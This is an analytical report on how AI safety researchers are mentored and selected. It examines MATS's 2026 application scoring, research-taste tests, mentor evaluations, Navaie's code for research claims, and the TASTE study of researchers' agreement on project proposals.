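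Wentworth also noticed that his game tree resembled builder/breaker, though he didn't say he had borrowed it. He took the resemblance as evidence that the exercise works. Paul Christiano had spent years on what Wentworth considered dead ends. Within months of adopting builder/breaker, Christiano arrived at the problem Wentworth was working on, how to find the things people care about inside an AI's model of the world. But this counts as success only if Wentworth was right about which problem matters.

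He was more doubtful about the training as a whole. Participants told him they got a lot out of doing each workshop once, but he didn't know how often people should repeat them, or "whether the workshops install the skills in a lasting way at all". He thought he would need more like a year to produce researchers with skills like his own. Much of the extra time would go on studying technical subjects and trying to solve famously hard problems outright, as he had done for at least a month at a time.

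### Mentoring at MATS in 2026

MATS's summer 2026 cohort, its largest up to then, had places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. That autumn, MATS began moving to three cohorts a year.

Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, usually on a project they develop with their mentor, and many stay on for another 6 to 12 months. They can expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and many get more. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that the median fellow in that cohort communicated with a mentor for two hours a week. Even so, fellows spend most of their time working alone or with one another, and few can watch a mentor work all day as an apprentice would.

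Research managers do some of the mentoring. MATS staff first tried this role in 2023 with Ethan Perez's fellows. They met each fellow weekly to ask how the project was going, what was holding it up, whether the fellow needed more computing power and what feedback they had for Perez, then sent him a summary. Perez said the notes provided almost all the value of his own individual check-ins with fellows. This part of mentoring was evidently easy to codify, since a good listener with a fixed list of questions could do most of it.

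The rest may be harder to delegate. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn laser building from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser. At MATS, 40% of the mentors who had research managers suggested their managers could use more research experience.

MATS depends on outside experts to choose its mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept only 80 fellows. Staff invited about 30 people from AI safety organisations and funders to advise them, and 12 were available. The median application had four reviewers. MATS generally accepted mentors with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, and some rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied.

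MATS calls its selection process a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisors, advisors choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their own projects. This lets people who know a subject judge the work in it, but a mentor whose methods look strange to most advisors needs someone to make an exception. MATS described the advisors only by type of workplace and subject area, and a commenter objected that this wasn't enough to tell whether their judgement deserved trust.

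### Different habits in different streams

A fellow's mentor largely determines which heuristics the fellow practises. Neel Nanda's fellows learn to pick problems that will matter for much more capable AI but that they can study on today's models, and to use whichever tool works, even if that only means reading what a model writes. In winter 2023–24 he took 30 people into a training phase. For three weeks they discussed papers, programmed in pairs and watched him do research live, so they could see what he did when an experiment gave a confusing result instead of only reading a post about how he works. They then spent two weeks on a project, and he chose 10 of them to continue, based mainly on how well that project went.

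Abram Demski's stream works on the theory of when people can justifiably trust an AI system. He says an applicant's fit is roughly proportional to "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". An applicant who scores 5 out of 10 on both skills gets 25, while one who scores 9 on one and 1 on the other gets 9. Demski allows for exceptions, but expects a strong philosopher with almost no mathematics to struggle with proofs, and a strong mathematician with no philosophy to struggle to see which theorems are worth proving. He meets each fellow for an hour every week and also holds a two-hour group meeting.

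Perez, Hubinger and many others share a "megastream", which starts with dozens of researchers pitching projects to the fellows. The fellows get about a week to try some of these projects and look for fatal problems before saying which they want. This week builds Steinhardt's de-risking into the timetable, so fellows practise it even if they have never read his essay.

Mentors also select for some habits instead of teaching them. Arthur Conmy, who runs another interpretability stream, says he finds it easier to steer a fellow's project than to teach someone from scratch to work fast. When his fellows work fast, it is at least partly because he looked for people who already did.

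### What participants say they gained

In a survey by Rocket and colleagues, the winter 2023–24 fellows reported average gains, on a ten-point scale, of 1.93 in breadth of knowledge, 1.53 in depth of technical skill and 1.35 in research taste. They rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average. Mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme for 38% of fellows, and half of the rest chose their peers.

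Breadth, which people can get largely from reading, improved more than taste, though you might expect taste to have improved the most if mentors mainly pass on tacit knowledge. But the differences are small, and fellows are poorly placed to judge their own taste. They can test their technical skill by trying to build something, but they may have to wait years to learn whether the directions they chose were good. A fellow whose taste has improved may also notice how bad it still is and give herself a low score.

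A fellow can also benefit from a mentor's research taste without acquiring it. One fellow wrote that their mentor's advice about research directions was consistently good, and that they would have done far less valuable research alone. The fellow may have learned to choose better, or the mentor may just have chosen well on the fellow's behalf. Only the fellow's choices after the mentoring ended would show which.

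Former fellows also credit the programme with things other than skill. In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents, MATS asked alumni how it had helped them:

| How MATS helped | Number of alumni |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |

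MATS alumni credited skill more often than any other single factor. MATS concluded that they mostly credit connections and credentials, but that holds only if several answers are added together. Still, a post can't provide a reference from a well-known mentor, which can help people get jobs even if their research hasn't improved.

These figures probably make the programme look better than it is, because, as MATS itself warns, the alumni who answer its surveys tend to be the engaged and successful ones. Testimonials are even weaker evidence, since mentors choose favourable ones for their advertisements. In Turner and Cloud's *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud*, for example, a former fellow recalls learning "how to make progress when everyone in the room is uncertain", which sounds like tacit knowledge.

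There was no comparison group either. 24% of the winter fellows thought that without MATS they might have done alignment research without a mentor, and 13% thought they might have found one elsewhere. Some of them would have improved anyway. The published ratings also don't separate what fellows learned from mentors from what they learned from posts they read during the same weeks. MATS could ask fellows to name a habit they had changed and say where they got it, then check a year later whether they still had it.

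### Methodological therapy

Mentors and programmes cannot easily correct a bad habit that nobody has noticed. In 2022 Adam Shimi and two colleagues at Conjecture, an alignment company in London, set out to find such habits in experienced researchers. They called a way of working a "cached methodology" if a researcher had followed it for so long that it no longer felt like a choice. They proposed "methodological therapy", which meant identifying these methods and then expanding or replacing them.

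They began by interviewing a few researchers, including Wentworth, Demski and Hubinger, about what slowed them down. The most common answer was running experiments, followed by formalising intuitions, fitting separate insights together and proving theorems. Shimi doubted that any of these was strictly necessary. For example, Einstein developed relativity without new experiments, by working from laws that other physicists had established.

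A commenter pointed out that each of Shimi's historical examples used at least one of the four activities. Physicists also divide the work, so Einstein could do without experiments partly because other people had run them. Shimi replied that the claim was only that researchers don't always need a particular activity. The commenter thought this was obvious, unless many researchers were copying methods without understanding them, and admitted having done some of this as a physics student. The supervisor's method had been a quick way to start, but the pressure to publish left too little time to examine its assumptions.

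Shimi's team planned a trial with Conjecture's interpretability researchers and the participants in Refine, a Conjecture programme for new alignment researchers. Another commenter recommended experimenting on newcomers, who would lose less valuable research if the therapy went wrong. When the team announced the trial, it had interviews and a list of questions, but no example of a researcher whose work had improved. The only benefit it reported was that the interviews had helped organise its own work.

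## How do informal judgements become written criteria, and do the criteria predict performance?

For most of MATS's history, each stream reviewed its own applicants, and a mentor could reject someone without writing down what was missing. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS scored applicants centrally before most mentors saw them, so it had to decide which qualities in an application indicated a promising researcher and how many points each was worth.

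The most detailed record of the results is a website with 31 analyses, dated 10 May 2026. It lists no author or publisher, but the source is almost certainly MATS (2026), because the site uses applicants' records and mentors' scores that outsiders would not have and recommends changes to the next round of selection. It reads like a working document for staff rather than an official statement. Its written summaries sometimes disagree with its tables, which are safer to rely on.

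### From application to offer

Applicants went through three stages:

1. They described their background and motivation and chose one or more broad research areas, called tracks. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short and suggested streams for the rest.
2. A language model graded their materials against written rubrics. On the Empirical track, which covers experimental work, MATS combined the grades into one composite score.
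3. The highest scorers applied to particular streams. Each stream ranked the applicants it wanted, and MATS made offers from the rankings.

The counts in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* cover all tracks:

| Point reached | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed Stage 1 | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached Stage 3 | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
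| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list. Stage 2 eliminated 1,187 people and the streams eliminated 615, so the written rubrics now reject about twice as many applicants as the mentors do.

The formula for the composite score appears in MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*:

Composite = (0.50 × research skills) + (0.35 × technical execution) + (0.15 × soft skills)

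Technical execution = (0.50 × machine learning engineering) + (0.30 × software engineering) + (0.20 × mathematics)

MATS multiplies an applicant's research skills score by 1.0 if her experience is directly relevant to the streams she chose, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area, and 0.60 if it is in a distant one.

Suppose an applicant scores 4 out of 5 for research skills in an adjacent area, 3 for machine learning engineering, 4 for software engineering, 2 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills.

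Research skills: 4 × 0.85 = 3.4

Technical execution: (0.50 × 3) + (0.30 × 4) + (0.20 × 2) = 3.1

Composite: (0.50 × 3.4) + (0.35 × 3.1) + (0.15 × 3) = 3.235

The applicant would have scored 3.535 with directly relevant experience and 2.735 with distant experience. Raising her mathematics grade from 2 to 5 would add 0.21, less than the 0.30 she loses for coming from an adjacent area. A mentor reading her application might have weighed the two the same way, or might have decided that a good researcher can change fields, but the formula uses the same weights for every applicant.

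Mentors sometimes disagreed with the rubric scores for individual applicants. Neel Nanda runs his own selection process alongside the central one, and 14 of his trainees had failed Stage 2. Streams still ranked 57% of them, mostly through Nanda's process. Because Nanda had already selected these trainees, their results show that the rubrics miss some good applicants, but not how many they miss in general.

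### Does the score agree with the mentors?

MATS tested how well the composite predicted which applicants at least one stream would rank. It used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one. Suppose the streams rank two applicants, who scored 60 and 50, and pass over three, who scored 55, 45 and 40. The ranked applicant has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 50 against 55, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An uninformative score would have an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would have an AUC of 1.

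The composite had an AUC of 0.82 among everyone on the Empirical track. The selection process guaranteed some of that accuracy, because a stream can't rank people whose low scores kept them out of Stage 3. Among those who reached Stage 3, the AUC was 0.68.

MATS set the formula's weights "by judgment, not by fitting to data", according to its analysis *Are the composite weights right?*. When the analysts gave all five components equal weight, the AUC was 0.675, compared with 0.674 for the official weights. Weights fitted to the streams' actual choices raised it to 0.710, although the analysts tested those weights on the same 480 people they had used to fit them, only 65 of whom had been successful. The fitted weight for machine learning engineering was zero, while the official formula gives it 17.5% of the total.

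So the exact split of 50, 35 and 15 matters little for predicting the streams' choices, though it could change the result for an applicant close to the cutoff.

### A written test of research taste

Many of the Empirical streams also asked applicants to take a research taste test. The test described an imaginary scenario involving nanobots, and applicants had to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. Graders scored each of the test's two parts and also gave a final score and a label such as "Exceeds expectations".

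A question about an imaginary research direction can't directly test whether someone picks productive directions, because nobody will carry out the research. Graders can only compare the answer with what the people who wrote the rubric think a researcher with good taste would say.

MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives the results for 393 people who took it:

| Label | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
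|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Cheated | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

"Cheated" means that MATS had flagged the applicant for misusing AI tools. This group's average was almost the same as the top group's. The most likely explanation is that AI tools could already write answers that score as excellent taste on the rubric. MATS finds it reassuring that streams ranked few of these applicants, but the streams could see the flag, and an applicant who cheated without getting caught would have looked talented to them.

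The test's AUC for predicting whether someone was ranked was 0.634, compared with 0.624 for the composite in the same people. Both 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.56 or 0.57 to 0.69, so the difference is too small to show that either predicts better.

It's more surprising that the two scores are almost unrelated, since research skills make up half of the composite and most people would call taste a research skill. Their rank correlation was 0.03, where 1 would mean that both scores put people in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. Perhaps taste doesn't show up on a CV, or perhaps the test measures something else, such as skill at writing about imaginary scenarios.

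Two unrelated scores that both predict the same thing should predict it better together. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the test's final score to the composite raised the AUC from 0.624 to 0.669. The interval for that gain runs from −0.005 to 0.095, so the test probably adds some predictive value but may add none.

Some of the agreement between the test and the streams' rankings may also come from the test influencing the rankings. The streams had opted in to the test and presumably looked at the results before ranking applicants. If a mentor ranked an applicant highly because of an "Exceeds expectations" result, the test would look more accurate than it was.

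In summer 2026, MATS applicants took the test only if their streams used it, but in the following rounds MATS listed research taste among the standardized assessments that Empirical applicants take in Stage 2, before they apply to any stream. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a successful applicant for autumn 2026 recalls a 90-minute exercise about a fictional AI scenario that involved coming up with hypotheses and prioritizing follow-ups. It seemed to test whether people could reason without being overconfident or getting distracted by irrelevant details. Nanda and Steinhardt teach much the same habits.

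The same applicant advises others to show taste in their essays by proposing original ideas, choosing topics that few people will write about, and avoiding follow-ups that a paper's authors suggest. This may well help applicants get in, but it is less obviously good advice for research, where a suggested follow-up may be the experiment most worth running.

A single test also can't show how quickly someone will improve. Lawrence Chan argued in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* that new researchers' taste is hard to assess because nearly all of them start with badly thought-out ideas and get better with practice. At Chan's first CFAR workshop, in 2015, the organiser said Chan was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety, but Chan later worked as a researcher at ARC.

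All of these AUC figures measure how well one judgement predicts another, since being ranked means that a mentor wanted to work with the applicant. An AUC of 1 for the composite or the taste test would mean that MATS had written down its mentors' preferences perfectly, but the mentors could still be choosing the wrong people.

### Streams reward different qualities

There may not be one set of preferences to write down. For MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, the analysts grouped the Empirical streams by subject and estimated how each quality affected an applicant's chance of being ranked:

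| Type of stream | Research skills | Machine learning engineering | Software engineering | Mathematics | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | +0.81 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +1.16 | +0.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | +0.10 | +0.31 | +0.14 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Control and oversight | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.49 | +0.15 | +0.46 |

Each number is the change in the log-odds of being ranked when one quality rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. At the interpretability streams, an applicant one standard deviation better at mathematics has about 3.2 times the odds of being ranked, since e^1.16 is 3.2. At the streams that test for dangerous capabilities, an applicant with soft skills one standard deviation better has odds about a third lower. That could be chance, or the soft-skills grade may mean something different to those mentors.

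The accompanying text says that control and oversight streams count mathematics as "strongly negative", but the table shows a small positive number. Both the text and the table show the difference between interpretability and the other streams.

Mathematics makes up only 7% of the composite, so a strong mathematician with modest engineering skills could fail Stage 2 and never reach the interpretability mentors who would most want her. The analysts recommend giving streams a separate advisory score for each type of work. But streams would see that score only for people who had passed the common cutoff, unless MATS also changed the cutoff.

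Individual streams differ even more. In MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, the correlation between a stream's ranking and the composite ranges from +0.88 for Roger Grosse's stream to −0.60 for Arthur Conmy's. A negative correlation means the stream tended to rank people with lower composite scores higher. Conmy looks for people who already work fast, and the formula has no separate term for speed. ARC's correlation was −0.52 and Abram Demski's was +0.15, which isn't surprising because both streams do theory and the composite was meant for experimental work.

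These numbers are very uncertain, though. Grosse and Conmy each ranked eight people, and ARC ranked six. If a mentor put eight people in random order, the correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.38, so with 25 streams you would expect a few large positive and negative values by chance. Every ranked applicant had also already beaten many others, which leaves smaller differences for the composite to detect.

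### Do the criteria predict how fellows perform?

To find out whether the criteria select good researchers, MATS needs a measure of how fellows perform after admission. It mostly uses the average of four scores that mentors give each fellow, for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the programme's mission.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses information available when fellows applied, such as their education and coding score, to predict their average mentor-evaluation scores. It reports how much of the variance these features explain, which is the share of the squared error removed by using the features instead of guessing the cohort's average for every fellow.

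The features explained 8% of the variance in the seventh cohort, 34% in the eighth and 26% in the ninth. The page summarises these figures as less than 25%, but those for the eighth and ninth cohorts are higher. Even explaining 34% of the variance doesn't help much in predicting individual results, because it reduces the typical error by only about a fifth.

The figures are also too high, because the samples are small. A regression fits its weights to the people it has, including their accidental quirks. With *k* useless features and *n* people, it will explain about *k*/(*n* − 1) of the variance by chance. The usual correction is

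adjusted share = 1 − (1 − *R*²)(*n* − 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1)

where *R*² is the uncorrected share. The analysts appear to have used five features for the seventh cohort and nine for each of the others.

| Cohort | Fellows | Variance explained | Expected from useless features | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% | 9% | about 0% |
| 8 | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

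The features did no better than random numbers in the seventh cohort and somewhat better in the later cohorts, perhaps because central reviewers had by then begun to score applicants for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. After the correction, all three figures are below 25%. A summary page, MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, lists smaller samples of 37 and 58 for the first two cohorts. If those are right, the corrected figures should be even lower.

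MATS concludes that it can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking the top fifth of applicants is largely guesswork.

Nobody had yet checked the summer 2026 composite against mentor evaluations, because that cohort had only just begun. The closest test is MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, which applies a simplified version of the language model's grading to earlier applicants. The model sorted the items on each CV into three levels of experience, and the analysts counted the items at each level. These counts explained 5% of the variance in evaluations in the eighth cohort and 6% in the ninth. Three useless features would be expected to explain about 4% and 5% by chance. The central reviewers' four scores explained 16% and 18%. MATS warns that the comparison is unfair because it leaves out most of the new rubric. The summer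 cohort has since finished, so MATS should now be able to make a fair comparison.

A reference from somebody at an AI safety organisation is another sign that counts for more in selection than afterwards. Of all the reference types, it best predicted being ranked. In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, ninth-cohort fellows with such a reference averaged 7.65 out of 10 in mentor evaluations, against 7.31 for those without one. But adding the reference to the central review scores did not improve predictions of those evaluations.

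### The coding test and the people who never got in

The clearest gap between selection and performance involves CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares its results with both admission and mentor evaluations:

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentor evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 |
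| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 |

Applicants with high coding scores were much more likely to get into MATS, but their mentors didn't rate them any higher. MATS calls this a paradox and recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. Autumn 2026 applicants took a different coding test, which was mainly about writing good evaluations of a language model's output. That description comes from an applicant who got in with a score of 435 out of 600, which was apparently near the bottom.

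Range restriction makes the paradox weaker evidence against coding tests than it looks. MATS has evaluations only for the people it admitted, who differ from one another much less than applicants as a whole did.

In a hypothetical pool of nine applicants, each has a different combination of two scores from 1 to 3, one for coding and one for everything else that matters. Each applicant's later performance is the sum of the two. Across all nine, coding correlates with performance at 0.71. If only applicants with totals of at least 5 are admitted, three remain, with coding and other scores of 2 and 3, 3 and 2, and 3 and 3. Among these three, the correlation is 0.50, though coding matters exactly as much as before.

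The two scores were also unrelated among the nine, but they correlated at −0.50 among the three, because anyone weaker at one thing had to be strong at the other to get in. MATS admitted people partly on their coding scores, so fellows with low scores probably had something else in their favour, which would also have helped them with their mentors.

The coding score therefore doesn't help MATS tell its fellows apart, but MATS doesn't know how people with very low scores would have done. If it dropped the test without replacing it, it might admit some of these people and see how they perform.

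Range restriction also affects the one comparison with a measure from outside MATS. The Anthropic and OpenAI megastream gave some applicants a five-hour take-home test in research engineering that was independent of MATS's rubric. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and this test among the 87 people who completed it (95% interval −0.17 to 0.26). All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so a correlation near zero was likely even if the composite works reasonably well on the full pool.

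Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found similar results in programmes that train people as both doctors and researchers. Nothing in the applications predicted performance during training or later research effort, even when they compared only the top and bottom fifths of students, which should have made any real effect easier to see. But they too could follow only applicants who had been admitted.

The best remedy is to admit people without regard to their scores and see how they do. For two years, the organisers of an effective altruism fellowship at Yale looked for evidence that their interview scores predicted how involved people became, and found none. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that they then ended up admitting everyone they interviewed, which would let them study the whole range of scores. This would be expensive for MATS, which pays for fellows'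 computing, and would also take up mentors' time. MATS could instead look up what rejected applicants went on to publish, which would take less money and time.

### What a mentor's score measures

Mentor evaluations are a better test than rankings because mentors have already seen the fellow work, but they are still not research results. A mentor usually picks the fellow, helps choose the project, and after about three months uses their own idea of good research to judge work whose value may not be clear for years.

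The four scores also overlap, so they are not four separate pieces of evidence. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between fellows. If the four scores were unrelated, the best combination would account for about 25%. In four cohorts it accounted for between 60% and 69%, and all four scores contributed about equally.

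MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who is impressed by a fellow's research also gives high marks for knowledge and commitment. But good fellows may simply be good at most things. To tell these explanations apart, MATS would need a second person to score the same fellows, or a separate test, such as one of their knowledge of AI safety. The four scores aren't fully interchangeable, since a second combination of them accounts for another 21% to 23%.

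Mentors' average ratings of fellows have hardly changed as MATS has changed its selection process. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports averages of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 for the sixth to ninth cohorts. The ninth cohort also had the largest share of fellows rated at least 8 out of 10 (40%). The analysis finds no clear improvement and suggests that applicant quality matters more than the rubric. But mentors may grade fellows against one another, or against what they have come to expect. If so, the average would stay close to 7 even if the fellows were getting better or worse.

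Publications don't depend on the mentor's opinion in the same way. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, application features predicted whether former fellows had published anything, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 in four cohorts. These results look much better than those for mentor evaluations, but the analysts tested each model on the same small group they had used to build it. The highest AUC, with an interval of 0.56 to 0.97, came from the eighth cohort, where 10 of 21 people had published. A model with several features can fit a group that small quite well even if none of the features actually predicts publication.

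In the eighth and ninth cohorts, the strongest predictor of publication was the reviewers' score for the applicant's publication record, so the main, unsurprising finding is that people who have published tend to publish again. The cohorts can't fairly be compared with one another because they had different amounts of time to publish. The 62% figure for the sixth cohort was measured after about two years, and the 14% figure for the ninth after about six months.

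Publication counts don't measure the quality of research. *MATS alumni impact analysis* describes an earlier survey in which 68% of alumni had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a LessWrong post. A better measure might be whether other researchers had reproduced a former fellow's main result or come to rely on it, but that data would take years to collect.

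### A code written from outside

MATS built its criteria largely from what its own mentors and staff value in people. In July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed criteria for research claims, drawn largely from other fields. Navaie starts from the idea that a safety researcher often has to show that something won't happen, even in rare cases or when somebody tries to cause it. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time gets an excellent average score, but a safety claim also has to cover the other 0.1%. Engineers who certify aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants have faced similar problems for decades, and Navaie borrows from their standards and from research on why scientific results fail to replicate.

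The result is a code with eight principles, among them independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. Journals, funders and laboratories could score a paper on each principle using a three-level rubric. The code also has four levels of disclosure, for results too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full, and seven measures against attempts to score well without doing better research. It is meant to make the evidence for a claim easier for outsiders to inspect and dispute. It does not certify any AI system as safe.

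Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers covered four practices besides independent verification:

| Practice | Papers that had it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting worst-case or adversarial results | 40% | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 10% | 2–40% |
| Independent verification | 0% | 0–28% |
| Stating remaining risks or uncertainty | 90% | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 10% | 2–40% |

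Navaie says the zero for independent verification shows that the practice can't be common. That is fair if "common" means half of all papers, but not if it means a quarter.

The intervals don't account for errors in the coding. Navaie did the coding alone, while also proposing a code to correct the faults in question. A borderline case, such as a paper that mentions a partial replication by former colleagues, could easily be coded either way. Navaie describes the pilot as indicative only and is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with a second, outside coder.

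A separate check of the full rubric on eight papers produced a κ of 0.79. This statistic measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

For example, two raters who agree on 90% of their judgements, when chance alone would give 52%, have a κ of 0.38/0.48, or 0.79. That is good agreement, and it means people can apply the rubric consistently, but not that papers with high scores are more likely to be right. To test that, somebody would have to score a set of papers, wait for other researchers to try to reproduce them, and check whether the results of high-scoring papers were reproduced more often.

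The results also depend heavily on how demanding each criterion is. Nine of the ten papers in the pilot discussed their limitations, which makes alignment researchers look candid about uncertainty. But the eight papers in the other check scored close to zero on the principle about uncertainty, because the full code asks for a structured list of uncertainties and a numerical estimate of the remaining risk. A laboratory that adopted the stricter version alone would look worse than competitors still using the easier one, and Navaie treats this as one of the main obstacles to getting any laboratory to adopt it first.

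## Do experienced researchers agree on which research is worth doing, and are they right?

A written test of research taste, such as the one MATS uses, depends on experienced researchers being able to recognise a good direction before anybody has pursued it. They would usually need to agree on which proposal is better, and the one they prefer would usually need to turn out better.

Agreement puts an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose two researchers pick the better proposal in each of many pairs, and they make the same pick in 60% of the pairs. In the other 40%, exactly one of them is right, which contributes 20 percentage points to their average accuracy. Their average accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 20%, if they are wrong every time they agree, to 80%, if they are right every time they agree.

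### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement among ten AI safety researchers from MATS and from Constellation, an independent AI safety research centre. They had between six months and four years of experience. The researchers judged 135 proposals for four-month projects. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 questions, such as how to predict attacks that nobody has designed a test for.

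Four researchers scored each proposal from 1, for a typical language model's idea, to 5, for one that a full-time safety researcher might have had. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in two pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, so partners couldn't raise the agreement rate by persuading each other.

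| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that the researchers' first judgements agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% you would expect from coin tosses. Discussion and confidence filtering together raised agreement to 68%. But when they counted judgements at every level of confidence, agreement fell slightly after discussion, to 49%, which is also within the range of chance.

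Among strongly confident judgements, agreement rose by nine percentage points, to 68%. That figure comes from only about 60 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 points, and the rise could be due to chance too. One researcher supplied about half of those comparisons, and that researcher's agreement with the others rose only from 59% to 62%.

Discussion may have taught people when to be confident. Before discussion, strongly confident judgements matched other researchers' views only three percentage points more often than weakly confident ones. Afterwards, the gap was 22 points. Someone who hears a good objection may keep the same score but stop being sure of it. Averaging two partners' original scores, without discussion, produced only 57% agreement.

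### How 135 proposals became 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues wanted a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, and a benchmark needs answers that most experts would accept. They therefore kept only the clearest judgements:

1. They took every pair of proposals scored by the same researcher, including pairs that answered different questions.
2. They kept a pair only if that researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion.
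3. They required the two scores to differ by at least two points out of five, which left 166 pairs.
4. One proposal appeared in 40 of those pairs, so they allowed each proposal to appear in at most ten. This left 92 pairs, made from 50 proposals.

Agreement was higher when only comparisons with a larger score gap were counted. It rose from 68% to 83% for proposals answering the same question, though only 18 of those comparisons remained, and from 64% to 79% for proposals answering different questions.

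Often no one besides the original researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues estimated agreement on the final 92 pairs by combining scores from different researchers. For each proposal, they picked a score at random from the discussion pair that didn't include the original researcher, then counted the higher-scoring proposal as preferred. This matched the original researcher's preference in 77% of 85 pairs, and the other seven were ties. A stricter method, which uses only researchers who scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs.

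The 77% also depends on which pairs they dropped in the last step. When they dropped pairs at random instead, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

The ten researchers scored an average of 54 proposals each, which makes 1,431 possible pairs per person and about 14,000 in total. The benchmark contains fewer than 1% of these pairs. Its 77% agreement rate shows that researchers usually agree when one of them sees a large difference between two proposals and feels sure of it, but most choices between proposals aren't that clear.

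### Why they disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
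| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how closely a proposal should answer its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements come from misreadings, confusion and gaps in knowledge, which better reading, clearer writing and a literature search might remove. Disagreements about facts and about the value of novelty are closer to what people mean by taste. An experiment could settle some of the factual ones, but not how much novelty is worth. In one discussion, one researcher liked a proposal because it was a simple first step, while the other thought it was unoriginal. They understood each other but didn't change their rankings.

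The researchers also spent an average of only ten minutes on each proposal. They worked alone on each set of 15 for 90 minutes, then discussed it for 60. A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. Some researchers were also judging work outside their specialty. The confidence filter removes many of those judgements from the benchmark, but the 53% figure still includes them.

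The proposals were unusually alike. One model wrote them all in the same format, and Baig and colleagues selected those that resembled projects researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship. About 72% of scores were 2 or 3. Small differences are harder to agree on, just as MATS finds it harder to predict performance among people it has already selected. The same ten researchers might agree much more often if the set included some obviously hopeless ideas.

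The researchers might also agree less often about larger questions. Every proposal was for an experimental project that two people could finish in four months. Nobody had to choose between Abram Demski's mathematical theory and Neel Nanda's experiments, or decide whether a whole research agenda deserved ten years of work. The study also included only ten researchers from two connected institutions, so it can't show how much the wider field agrees.

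### How AI models scored

Baig and colleagues then asked AI models which proposal in each of the 92 pairs the researcher had preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with 60%. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Grok 4.5 58%, Opus 5 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, with 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so only Fable 5's score was distinguishable from chance, and only narrowly. The small, older Haiku 4.5 scored 56%, ahead of several much more capable models.

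The models had particular trouble with the 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question. When Fable 5 could see the question, it got 31% of these pairs right, compared with 69% of the other 74. Its explanations suggested that it often chose whichever proposal answered the question better, although raters were told not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on these 18 pairs by an average of 17 points.

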